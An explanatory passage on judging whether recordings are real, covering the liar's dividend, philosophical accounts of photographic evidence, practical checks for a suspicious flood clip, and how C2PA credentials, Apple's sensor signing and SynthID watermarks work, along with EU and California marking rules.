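Counts have similar problems. The Quantum Record's *Rapid Increase in Fake Online Content Highlights Urgent Need for AI Detection* describes how Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account and classified the first 500 short videos it was shown. About a third were "brainrot", a category that Kapwing groups with AI slop and defines partly as content made to grab attention. That figure reflects what YouTube recommends to one new user. An established user might see a very different mix, and an insurer checking photographs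 of dented cars would learn almost nothing from it.

A single figure for the share of all online recordings that are fake would be of limited use even if it were accurate. To judge a recording of a politician, a viewer needs to know how often recordings like it are fake. If she uses a figure inflated by cartoonish AI videos, she will be too ready to believe a politician who says the recording isn't real.

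### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of dismissing true evidence as fake. People have always been able to deny what they did, but a recording used to make denial difficult. Now that viewers know a computer can produce such a recording, the person in it can say it was faked.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as an application of Bayes' rule. A voter sees a genuine recording that has passed whatever check she or her platform uses. The dividend is the probability she should still give to its being fake. In the simplest version, which ignores signed recordings, this is

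dividend = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Here π is the share of such recordings that the voter believes are fake, s is the share of fakes that the check flags, and f is the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags. If the check is no better than guessing, s equals f and the dividend is π. A voter who believes half of such recordings are fake then gives the liar an even chance of telling the truth. If the check flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine recordings, the dividend falls to about 10% for this voter, and to about 1% for a voter who thinks only one recording in ten is fake.

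A liar can therefore benefit from exaggerated estimates of how common fakes are. The formula leaves out the denial itself, which should be weak evidence that a recording is fake, because guilty people have good reason to deny genuine recordings just as innocent people deny fake ones. The more guilty people do so, the closer the likelihood ratio of a denial comes to 1.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether voters reward politicians who call genuine reports fake. They ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a response, invented by the researchers, in which the politician called the report fake. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can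 know what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents.

Both versions of the claim of fakery raised support for the politician when participants read written reports, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with silence. In the first experiment, 44% of participants opposed the politician when there was no response, compared with 32% to 34% after a claim of fakery. Even supporters of the opposing party became less opposed to the politician.

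The tactic mostly failed against video. It had no significant effect in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then, 8% of participants had not heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in the first experiment. Growing awareness might explain the change, but so might the midterm elections, which had just taken place, or the researchers' use of different companies to recruit the two groups.

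Claiming fakery earned more support than an apology, but its advantage over a plain denial was small and could have been chance (p = 0.17). It did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. Earlier experiments found no effect on belief, but in the last one, which asked whether the politician "really said" the words, claiming fakery lowered belief from 44% to about 35%. Some voters may therefore have supported the politician for reasons other than believing the claim.

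Grohmann and colleagues found a larger effect for video. Their 182 participants, mostly students in Germany, watched genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words, accompanied by a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology.

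This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because Schiff and colleagues' video test compared the claim with silence rather than an apology. An apology admits to being drunk at work, so the damage it does could explain much of the gap. The belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the effect. The experiment also took place in early 2024, so the evidence is older than its publication date suggests.

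Perhaps its most worrying result is that, after the apology, people gave one of the two genuine videos an average of 4.1 on a scale where 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant "technically manipulated". The politician had apparently just confirmed that the video was real. The rating may be partly due to the slurred speech, which can look like tampering, and to the definition of deepfakes that came just before the question. Even so, these viewers didn't accept the video as conclusive.

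Recent cases add little evidence about how often the tactic works. CBS News describes a missile strike on an Iranian elementary school in February 2026 that killed more than 150 people. Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American. President Trump initially suggested that someone else might have fired it, saying that other countries also buy Tomahawks. That suggestion disputes who fired the missile and could be true even if the video is real.

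In court, claiming that a recording is fake can be useful even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a military commander on trial who says that someone cloned his voice in a video that shows him giving an unlawful order. He can make this claim with almost no effort, but the prosecution could need time and expert witnesses to answer it.

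## What can a viewer go by when a recording shows no flaws?

A politician who calls a genuine recording fake attacks a kind of evidence that people have relied on for well over a century. What could replace it depends on why recordings were so convincing.

### Why recordings were good evidence

In 1984 the philosopher Kendall Walton argued that photographs are "transparent", so that someone looking at a photograph literally sees its subject, as one might through a telescope. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, explains this view using two pictures of Queen Victoria's dog Looty, a painting by Friedrich Wilhelm Keyl from 1861 and a photograph by William Bambridge from 1865. Keyl could have painted Looty with longer ears if he thought they would look better, but Bambridge's opinion of her ears made no difference to what his camera recorded. Walton's view is controversial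 because it implies that people can see a dog that died 140 years ago.

One can accept that a photograph depends on its scene without accepting that people see the scene itself through the photograph. Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* (2004), attribute the special status of photographs to the information they carry. A photograph shows what a thing looks like, even if the viewer doesn't know where the thing is.

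A photograph's value as evidence doesn't depend on the photographer's honesty the way a statement's depends on the speaker's. Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the philosophical literature, *Deepfakes*, quotes Richard Moran's example of a photograph taken in a park. If we learn that the photographer isn't presenting it as a true record, it is still as good a record as before. Photographs can even show what their makers would rather hide. The philosopher Catharine Abell points out that eBay shoppers study photographs for flaws that a drawing would leave out.

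All this helps only a viewer who knows that a camera made the picture. In a later reply, *Photography and Its Epistemic Values*, Cohen and Meskin add that people treat a picture as evidence only if they recognise it as a type they believe carries information. A synthetic flood clip depends on a prompt and training data, and it would look the same if the river had never risen. Once such clips are flawless, a genuine recording still depends on its scene, but the viewer can't tell which clips are genuine.

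### Does a genuine video now carry less information?

The philosopher Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that synthetic media reduce the information that videos carry, even when the particular video is genuine. He uses a definition by Brian Skyrms, in which a signal R carries the information that S is true if

P(R | S) > P(R | not S)

To carry the information that S is true, a signal has to be more probable if S is true than if S is false. The bigger the difference, the more information the signal carries. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains this with Fallis's example of the venomous coral snake. Its colouring is a less reliable sign of venom in places where harmless king snakes have similar colouring, even though the coral snakes haven't changed.

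Suppose a video appears to show a minister taking a bribe. To use made-up figures, say there is a 20% chance that such a video would surface if he took it. If he didn't, the chance of a convincing video surfacing used to be 0.1%, and generators have raised it to 2%. The video was once 200 times as likely to surface if he was guilty as if he was innocent, and is now only 10 times as likely. A viewer who had put the chance of a bribe at 1% would once have raised it to 67% after watching, but should now raise it to only 9%. This holds even if the video is genuine, because she can't tell that it is.

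A viewer can also be right by luck. In *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, Taylor Matthews imagines a radiologist who correctly reads a healthy scan, unaware that a hacker has added tumours to all the others in the batch. His belief is true, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge. If the hacker had altered only one other scan, most people would probably say that the radiologist does know. This fits Fallis's view that the damage from deepfakes comes in degrees.

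Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga think the damage from fake videos will limit itself, according to Cavedon-Taylor. If fakes were everywhere, people would stop believing videos, and fakers would have less reason to make them. Similarly, if harmless snakes that copy the warning colours of dangerous ones became too common, predators would ignore the colours and the mimics would lose their protection.

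This argument works best for fakers who need people to believe them. Rini quotes a 2018 Reddit post requesting a compromising fake video of the Chechen leader. The poster expected everyone to know the video was fake, but thought it would damage the leader's reputation anyway. Others make synthetic clips for entertainment or advertising money, and could keep making them after most viewers had stopped believing what they saw. Those clips would continue to reduce the information in genuine videos.

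### Recordings as a check on speakers

Rini is more concerned with how recordings affect the people who might appear in them. In 1974 President Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. Then he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's investigation, and within weeks he resigned. Rini calls this use of a recording "acute correction". She considers a less visible effect more important. People who know a camera may have caught an event have a reason to describe it truthfully.

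If anyone can plausibly dismiss a recording as fake, both effects weaken. A video then becomes more like a painting or a statement, only as trustworthy as the person presenting it, and can no longer settle the matter when two people's accounts conflict. Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" and fears that repeated public disputes over their authenticity will erode that role.

Rini argues that people have lived with Photoshop for decades without such a collapse because they could check photographs against video. When a photograph from 2019 seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger on stage, a journalist looked for a video to find out what had happened. There is no comparable way to check video. Rini also expects synthetic recordings to appear faster and in larger numbers than doctored photographs did.

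Rini supports her account with striking cases but little data. She suspects that people have told fewer lies since recording became widespread, which would be hard to test. The American experiments of 2021 and 2022 on the liar's dividend suggest that recordings still worked fairly well as a check then, because claims of fakery mostly failed when the evidence was video.

### Did people ever trust the camera alone?

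Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues that trust in recordings has always depended on people as well as cameras. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, even without knowing who they are. Similarly, people who trust a news photograph rely on a practice in which photographers and editors mostly follow rules against tampering and punish those who break them. On this view, deceptive synthetic media make an already imperfect practice less reliable but don't change its basic nature.

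Habgood-Coote supports this with a long history of fakes. After William Mumler went on trial in 1869 over his photographs of "spirits", a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later, the photographer Eugène Appert faked pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, a revolutionary government that had just fallen. He posed actors, replaced their heads with those of real Communards and pasted the figures onto photographs of the streets. Newspapers also printed heavily altered pictures for decades. In Habgood-Coote's account, this changed because press photographers made truthfulness part of their professional identity and "faker" an insult.

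Some of his argument is out of date. He treats the clumsy 2022 deepfakes of presidents Zelensky and Putin as typical, but people in recent tests could barely tell the best synthetic images, voices and videos from real ones. The history is also less reassuring than he suggests. Appert needed actors and a lot of handiwork for each picture, and a press photographer caught faking could lose their job, whereas someone posting anonymously today needs only a prompt and has no editor. But his point about practices doesn't depend on fakes being bad or hard to make, because a viewer who can't judge a clip by looking at it can still ask who checked it.

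### What evidence would favour each view?

Fallis, Rini and Habgood-Coote all expect some loss of reliability, so a finding that people trust videos less wouldn't decide between them.

To test Fallis's claim, researchers could collect convincing clips of one kind, such as politicians' gaffes, find out which of the events happened, and repeat this every year. They would also need to know how often real gaffes produce a clip. With more phones, more real events get filmed, which could offset some of the damage from fakes.

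Rini's view predicts a change in what people say. On this view, public figures now lie less freely about events that cameras probably caught than about private conversations. If they began to lie equally freely about both, recordings would no longer be restraining them.

A useful way to test Habgood-Coote's view is to compare news organisations that punish manipulation with accounts that nobody polices. Both now have access to the same generators. If the organisations' videos stayed reliable and trusted while the other accounts' videos became less so, the practice of punishing manipulation would matter more than the technology. A similar decline in both would support Rini's view.

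Cavedon-Taylor reports that Harris, in an earlier paper, took a position close to Habgood-Coote's. Harris conceded that video on its own may lose much of its value, but thought that video from an appropriate source would lose much less. A viewer would then rely less on what she can see in a video and more on her choice of sources.

### Checking one flawless clip

Suppose the woman with the phone sees a clip of brown water sweeping a bus off a bridge, captioned "Trishuli Bazaar, this morning". Nothing in it looks wrong, but she can still check it against facts from outside the clip, much as a person can check a vivid memory of a party against the fact that one of the guests they remember was out of town.

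1. *Leave the page and find out who published it.* The caption, the profile and even some of the comments may all come from the person who wants her to believe the clip. She opens a new tab and searches for what others say about the account, and for other reports of the bridge. Researchers call this lateral reading. An account that posted dance videos from another country until yesterday is a poor source on a Nepalese flood.

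2. *Find the earliest copy.* She puts a few still frames into a reverse image search, which looks for matching pictures online. If a copy from July turns up, the caption is false, whether or not the footage is synthetic. If the oldest copy is from this morning, she has learned much less, because a clip generated this morning would give the same result.

3. *Look for independent recordings.* Other people in a town would probably have filmed a bus falling into a river. Cropped or mirrored copies don't count, since they come from the same file. She needs another angle from another person, showing the same bus and the same sequence of events.

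4. *Check the place.* She compares the bridge, the buildings and the line of the hills with maps, satellite pictures and older photographs. The synthetic before-and-after pictures of Trishuli Bazaar failed this test.

5. *Check the weather and the time.* Long shadows don't fit a caption that says noon, and dry streets don't fit a report of heavy rain at that hour.

A clear mismatch can rule out the caption, but a match is weaker evidence that the caption is true. A faker can take a real photograph of the bridge and use a generator to add the water and the bus, and the clip will still match the real place.

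The context around an image is not a reliable guide to whether it is real. In a master's thesis, *The Impact of Contextual Information in Social Media Posts*, Heikkilä (2026) showed 73 cybersecurity students images with and without details of a social media post. Suspicious context made them more accurate on deepfakes but less accurate on authentic images. The students were also more confident with context, but greater confidence didn't go with greater accuracy. They seem to have relied on the context even when it was misleading, which is a problem if a faker wrote it.

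People can learn to check online material by looking up its source elsewhere on the internet. Sam Wineburg and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, compared 271 American high-school students who had six lessons on the methods of professional fact-checkers with 228 who had their usual classes. Those who had the lessons improved more at judging the credibility of online material. The researchers matched the two groups instead of assigning students at random, so other differences between the classes may have contributed. The lessons also covered online sources in general, and even a well-trained student may find little about a new clip from an unknown account.

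### How one online community decides

People who enjoy spotting AI don't necessarily check this way either. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) studied a year of activity on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community where members judge together whether images, videos and sounds are AI-generated. In some posts the submitter already knows the answer and is testing the others. Anyone who says "AI" has to give a reason. After 12 hours, a moderation bot posts a score for the community's overall opinion and asks the submitter for the answer.

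The community correctly judged 72.3% of the 285 posts that had both a score and an answer. It identified 95 of the 119 AI items but mistook 55 of the 166 real ones for synthetic. With "synthetic" as the signal, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.3 and response bias (c) was about −0.2. Members therefore leaned towards "synthetic", whereas participants in many laboratory tests leaned towards "real".

This leaning grew over the year. The odds that the community would reject a real item rose by about 16% a month. Its accuracy on AI items improved at a similar rate, although that trend narrowly missed statistical significance. Its overall accuracy didn't change significantly. This pattern is consistent with members becoming more suspicious without getting better at telling real items from AI ones. Generators and the mix of posts also changed during the year, so suspicion may not fully explain it.

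The answers counted as correct are the ones submitters reported, and they reported one for only 37% of these posts. Members could also read each other's comments before deciding, so the score doesn't combine independent judgments.

Elmas used language models to classify the arguments members made in 10,745 comments that gave a reason. Some comments contained more than one kind of argument.

| What the argument was about | Share of comments | Share of these that concluded "AI" |
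|---|---|---|
| Something visible or audible in the item | 70.5% | 58.5% |
| Whether the scene or the poster's motive was plausible | 20.7% | 57.2% |
| Consistency between frames or images | 10.4% | 48.3% |
| What AI can and can't do | 8.1% | 37.8% |
| The member's own expertise in the subject | 4.4% | 34.9% |
| A search for the item's origin | 3.9% | 31.7% |

Many of the arguments in the first row depend on artifacts that are disappearing. Of those comments, 26% mentioned blurring, warping or other rendering faults, 19% physics or movement, 13% text and fine detail, and 13% anatomy. In about two-thirds of the comments on anatomy or rendering faults, members concluded "AI". Comments on text were divided, because some members took garbled text as proof of AI and others took legible text as proof of a camera. Both arguments become weaker as generators get better at text.

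Expertise may stay useful for longer, since a horse owner can notice a wrong gait that other viewers might miss. But a wrong gait is also an artifact, and generators may eventually correct it. Searching for an item's origin doesn't depend on finding a flaw. Arguments based on origin were the rarest kind in the guessing game, partly because its rules forbid members to post the answer.

Searches for origin appeared in 20.6% of the program's summaries of whole discussions, about five times their share of individual comments. Elmas takes this as a sign that communities pick out reliable evidence. A simpler explanation is that each summary covers many comments. If each comment had a 3.9% chance of mentioning a search, about 21% of discussions with six comments would contain at least one. Elmas also compares arguments by the verdict they supported, not by how often they were right. Searching for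 the origin plausibly works better than looking for flaws, but this study doesn't test that.

### When outside checks fail

In the first hours after a disaster, there may be no second recording or news report to find. Suppose that half of all captions on clips like the one of the bus are true, and that within an hour a second, apparently independent recording turns up for 30% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. Finding one would raise the probability that the caption is true from 50% to 97%, but finding none would lower it only to 41%. These figures are invented, but not finding a second recording early on will usually be weak evidence that a caption is false, especially if the flood has also cut off the town's phones. Often the best she can do is wait before sharing the clip.

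A private call leaves even less to search for, because nobody else has a recording of it. The caller can also insist on an immediate answer. In 2019, according to Cavedon-Taylor, criminals used a synthetic voice to defraud the head of a British energy firm of roughly £200,000. The closest thing to lateral reading is to hang up and ring the person the caller claims to be, using a number the listener already had, so that the caller doesn't also control how the message is checked.

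Corroborating material may also be synthetic. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter's arm, and pointed out that no camera had caught it. Reporters then found two videos of him doing it, shot from different angles. Rini notes that the videos were convincing because nobody thought anyone could fake a matching pair so quickly. If fakers can now add a second angle to 10% of false clips instead of 1%, finding one raises the probability that the clip in the flood example is real to 75% instead of 97%.

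More clips from unknown accounts won't help much in that case, since one person could have made them all. The woman needs sources that a single faker is unlikely to control, such as a news agency with its own reporter in the town, or a friend there she can phone. A camera that signs its recordings might be another such source.

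## What can watermarks and signed records prove about a file?

Some cameras now attach a signed record to each picture they take, and several AI companies hide a watermark in each picture their models generate. Software can check for both without looking for mistakes in the picture, so these checks won't become useless just because generators make fewer mistakes, as looking for malformed hands has. But signatures and watermarks are evidence only about the file, not about whether the depicted event happened.

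### A photograph with Content Credentials

Suppose a news agency photographer takes a picture of a damaged bridge in Trishuli Bazaar. Her camera supports Content Credentials, the open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) for signed provenance records.

When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera runs the picture's data through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash, and it should be practically impossible to find another picture with the same hash. The camera also records details such as its model and the time. In the standard, these statements and the hash are all called "assertions".

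The camera then lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a "claim" and signs the claim. Signing uses a pair of long numbers called keys. The camera produces the signature with the private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can use the public key to check that the matching private key produced it. In C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the assertions, claim and signature together form a "manifest". If someone later changes the recorded time, the hash of that assertion no longer matches the one in the claim. If they also change the claim to match, the signature check fails.

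At the agency, an editor crops and brightens the picture. This changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard adds a second manifest, with a hash of the new version, a list of the edits and a new signature. It keeps the camera's manifest as part of the history. The agency can sign the picture again when it publishes it.

A reader's software then recomputes the hash from the published picture, compares it with the one in the manifest and checks the signature. Anyone can make a pair of keys, so a faker could sign a synthetic picture in the name of an invented news agency, and the signature would be mathematically valid. The software therefore also checks whether the signer's certificate, which ties the public key to an organisation, traces back to a trust list. C2PA (2025) describes one trust list for signers and another for the authorities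 that issue time stamps. Certificates expire, but a trusted time stamp lets software establish years later that the certificate was valid when the camera signed the picture.

If every check succeeds, the reader knows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The rest of the record is only as reliable as the signer. A camera set to the wrong date will sign the wrong date, and a signing camera would have produced a valid record for the staged video of drowned women. That record would still have been useful, because a date no later than 3 July would have contradicted the August caption.

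Many readers will never see the record. It is metadata stored in the file alongside the picture, so a screenshot doesn't copy it. Platforms also commonly strip it during upload, according to gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (2026). The standard partly addresses this by allowing what the explainer site imgkey calls a "soft binding", a watermark or a short code derived from how the picture looks, which stays the same after moderate changes. Software can use it to look up a stored copy of the record. The match is weaker evidence than a hash because a code that survives compression might also survive a small but important alteration, so the reader would still have to compare her copy with the original.

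Signed records also depend on standard algorithms for hashes and signatures. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms.

### Signing inside the sensor

On 15 September 2026, Apple (2026) published the design of Reference Image, an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple objects that systems based on C2PA attach the record after capture, so an attacker who controls the phone's software could substitute another picture before the phone signs it. In Apple's design, the sensor signs the raw pixel data immediately, so any later change breaks the signature.

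People can't view raw sensor data as a picture. If the photographer wants to use this "digital negative", her phone sends it to Apple's servers, which check it, do the minimum processing needed to make it viewable and add Apple's signature. She then has her ordinary photo, which she can edit freely, and a reference image of what the sensor captured. Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS, who has argued for such cameras for more than a decade, points out in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) that anything the photographer removes from the ordinary photo remains in the reference image.

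Apple uses its own signed time stamps, rather than the phone's clock, to establish when a picture was taken. The phone fetches a stamp every 15 minutes on average, and another after taking the picture. If the last stamp before the picture is from 14:02 and the one after it is from 14:09, the photographer must have taken it in those seven minutes. In a town where a flood has cut off the network, the gap could be hours or days. But if the last stamp before the picture was from the morning of 26 August, it would still show that the picture wasn't from July.

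It would not rule out that the scene was from July, because she could have photographed an old picture on a screen. The sensor would then sign an accurate record of the light from the screen. Developers raised this objection after Apple published the design, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Apple also uses an AI model to check whether the raw data look as expected for its sensors, and it can revoke images from a sensor whose data drift too far from what is expected. But Gregory notes that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether this includes checking for photographs of screens, which specialist camera apps have tried to catch for some time. A valid Reference Image therefore proves that light reached an iPhone sensor during a certain period, but the viewer still has to judge what the light came from.

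### A generated picture with a watermark

Now suppose a hoaxer asks Google's image generator for the same bridge with a bus falling off it. Google watermarks all its AI-generated images with a system called SynthID, which *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

Once the generator has finished, a second program, the encoder, changes the pixels so slightly that people shouldn't see the difference. During development, team members compared marked and unmarked copies side by side, and aimed for a mark so faint that they could pick out the marked copy only 40% to 60% of the time. The encoder can also hide a message, called the payload, which can distinguish one model or customer from another. The payload is 136 bits long in the version Google offers to partners.

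The hoaxer posts the picture, the platform compresses it and somebody crops it. Its hash would no longer match the original's, but Google trained the watermark to survive common changes like these. A viewer can upload her copy to Google's detector, where a program called the decoder scores it. If the score is above a threshold, the detector reports a watermark.

This threshold works like the criterion in signal detection theory. Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version with the threshold set so that 0.1% of unmarked images would cause a false alarm. They watermarked 10,000 photographs and altered them in 30 ways, including rotation, compression and added text. The decoder found 99.98% of the watermarks when the changes varied randomly in strength and 99.72% when they were most severe. The best competing systems found 91% and 83%, respectively.

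Google ran these tests on its own product, and even a severe rotation is not a deliberate attack. Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible, so they try to make attacks difficult and expensive. A stronger watermark would be harder to remove but easier to see. One competing system resisted several kinds of change very well but left visible flaws in many pictures.

At these rates, a detected watermark is strong evidence that an image is synthetic. If 60% of synthetic images carry one, a detection is about 600 times as likely for a synthetic image as for a real one. By comparison, the average participant in Tan and colleagues' experiment was only about 1.8 times as likely to call an image synthetic when it was synthetic as when it was real. In a feed where one image in ten is synthetic, detecting a watermark would raise the probability that an image is synthetic from 10%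 to 98.5%. But if only one image in 1,000 were synthetic, a detection would raise that probability to only about 38%, because false alarms would outnumber correct detections.

Google opened its detector to the public in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that Google describes false positives as very rare but gives no rate. The detector may use a stricter threshold than the test did. People make about a million checks a day with Google's tools. If half of those checks were on files without a watermark, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean 500 false positives a day.

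According to Google, a positive result from its SynthID watermark detector means that a participating model probably generated or edited the file. Simons (2026) slightly overstates this in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, writing that the watermark almost guarantees that AI generated the file. A genuine photograph of a bridge could carry the mark if its owner had used an AI tool to remove a lamp post. The detector flags the marked segments of video and audio, but for a still image it reports only whether there is a mark. A politician could cite the mark to dismiss a photograph that was accurate in every important way.

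Attackers may also forge a watermark to make a genuine picture look synthetic, or remove one to make a synthetic picture look genuine. To guard against forgery, a company can store a compact description of every image it generates. It then treats an image as its own only if the image has the right payload and resembles one in the database. A database alone would be less reliable, because the chance of an accidental match grows with its size.

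### Software that guesses from the pixels

The detector that gave the San Francisco flood video a 99.6% probability of being AI-generated doesn't need a watermark, so it is useful for files from generators that don't add one. Developers train such software on real and synthetic examples, and it learns whatever statistical differences it can find between them.

But this software, like people who look for malformed hands, depends on differences that the next generator may not produce. A company that watermarks its pictures, by contrast, wants its own detector to succeed. The four general-purpose AI models that Tan and colleagues tested rarely caught images from Gemini 3 Pro Image. Because that is a Google model, its images presumably carried SynthID watermarks, and Google's detector might well have found nearly all of them. Specialised detectors may do better than those four models, but Gowal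 and colleagues consider them generally less reliable than watermarks.

Even a correct guess from the pixels doesn't usually establish which tool made the file. As with a human verdict, how much to trust a 99.6% score depends on the base rate and on how often real videos score that high.

### What does a missing mark mean?

A check for watermarks or credentials will find nothing in most files. How much a viewer can learn from that depends on how common marks are among real files and among synthetic ones.

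Suppose that 60% of synthetic images carry a watermark that the viewer's software can detect, and that false alarms are negligible. The software then finds nothing in 40% of synthetic images and practically all real ones, so the likelihood ratio for a negative result is 0.4. If the viewer initially thought an image was 50% likely to be synthetic, a negative result lowers that probability to about 29% by Bayes' rule.

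This works only if the image comes from someone who didn't think about watermarks. If a deceiver picks a generator that leaves no mark, the check will find no watermark, just as it would for a real photograph. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability that the image is fake stays at 50%. The calculation should therefore use the share of marked images among the fakes a viewer is likely to see, which could be much lower than 60% in a dispute over money or an election.

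Missing camera credentials are some evidence that a file is synthetic, because synthetic files lack them more often than real photographs do. If a share r of real photographs carries credentials and no synthetic image does, finding none gives a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − r) in favor of synthetic.

| What is missing | Share of files that carry it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of synthetic, starting from 50% |
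|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 60% of synthetic images | 0.40 | 29% |
| Watermark | None, because the deceiver chose an unmarked tool | 1 | 50% |
| Camera credentials | 5% of real photographs | 1.05 | 51% |
| Camera credentials | 50% of real photographs | 2 | 67% |
| Camera credentials | 95% of real photographs | 20 | 95% |

As long as few cameras sign their pictures, a missing signature is almost no evidence that a picture is synthetic. It would be strong evidence if nearly all cameras signed their pictures and the signatures reached the viewer. If 95% of photographs started with signatures but platforms stripped nine out of ten, only 9.5% of the photographs in the feed would still have them. A missing signature would then be only about 1.1 times as likely for a synthetic image as for a photograph.

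### From catching fakes to proving what is real

Watermarks will probably never cover all synthetic images, because people can run some generators on their own computers. In October 2026 gen-ai.news described a new image model, FLUX 3 Image Klein, that anyone can download and run on a consumer graphics card. In a system like SynthID, the watermarking step is separate from the generator, so a person who controls the computer can skip that step. Camera makers face no such obstacle to signing most real photographs, although replacing the cameras already in use would take years.

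The Japanese journalist Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"), writes that people originally hoped C2PA would help expose fakes. Now that generated footage often has no visible flaws, the problem is how to sign real footage. One of Kodera's examples is Ukraine's public broadcaster, which has faced disinformation throughout the war. A broadcaster can't refute every fake, but it can give viewers a way to check that footage bearing its name came from it.

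Broadcasters who met in Tokyo on 13 October discussed how to make the record survive "glass to glass", from the camera lens to the viewer's screen. Sony released the first camcorder with C2PA support in 2025, and Adobe Premiere can handle the records, but specialist news-editing programs can't. Servers, encoders and archives also need to preserve them. If each of five steps kept the record 90% of the time, only 59% of the footage would still have it at the end. Kodera therefore recommends that broadcasters measure how often records survive their own workflow.

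### Who marks their output?

Google's detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Simons reports that support for Apple is coming soon. More than 180 billion images and videos carry SynthID watermarks, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). To get the share needed for the calculation above, a viewer would also have to know the total number of synthetic images and videos.

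Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would mark the output of its model Claude. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) reports that images will carry C2PA records and that models released after 2 August will also watermark text. Anthropic warns that its tools may miss the watermark in short or heavily edited passages.

On 2 December the French company Mistral released a similar combination of text watermarks and C2PA records for files. According to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, marking is always on in its assistant, Vibe, but off by default for developers using its models through its programming interface, because some may want to add their own marks. So output from a company's models can be unmarked even if the company offers marking. Mistral's text detector can also flag a whole document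 when AI wrote only part of it.

Each watermark needs its own detector. Google's detector can't find Mistral's watermark, for example, and Mistral has its own page for checking. Someone with a file of unknown origin would have to try one detector after another, and even if none of them found a watermark, the file could still have come from a generator that doesn't add one.

### What the law requires

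The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form (Article 50(2)). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), this applies from 2 August 2026 to systems that enter the market on or after that date. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, gave older systems until 2 December to comply. Mistral released its marking feature on the day this extension ended.

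The amendment did not delay the other duties in Article 50, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Since 2 August, people and organisations that use AI professionally have had to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Companies don't have to mark content that was in circulation before that date, according to Cobalt, another law firm. Much of the older synthetic material online will therefore stay unmarked. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg.

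A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. The European Commission published the final version on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). It had 190 signatories (CADE, *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*), including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

Under the code, providers combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, so that one may survive if the other is lost. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's requirements for metadata. Text of fewer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) doesn't need a watermark. The law firm Freshfields notes that an earlier draft required a watermark that anyone could read, but the final code lists this as one option among several. Viewers are therefore more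 likely to have to keep trying detectors one by one.

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, covers online platforms and camera makers as well as AI providers. From 2 August 2026, large providers of generative AI must put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and offer a free detection tool. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must show users the provenance data they find in files, and from 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras must offer to include such data. The platform rule may matter most to viewers, since a signature can't help them if the platform has stripped it.

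### The risk to photographers

A signed record can protect a photographer from accusations of fakery, but it can also reveal who she is. Masnick (2026) describes a WITNESS report on this danger. In one of the report's scenarios, a documentary filmmaker installs editing software that supports C2PA and enters her name when she sets it up. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, so the clip includes her name even though she used no AI.

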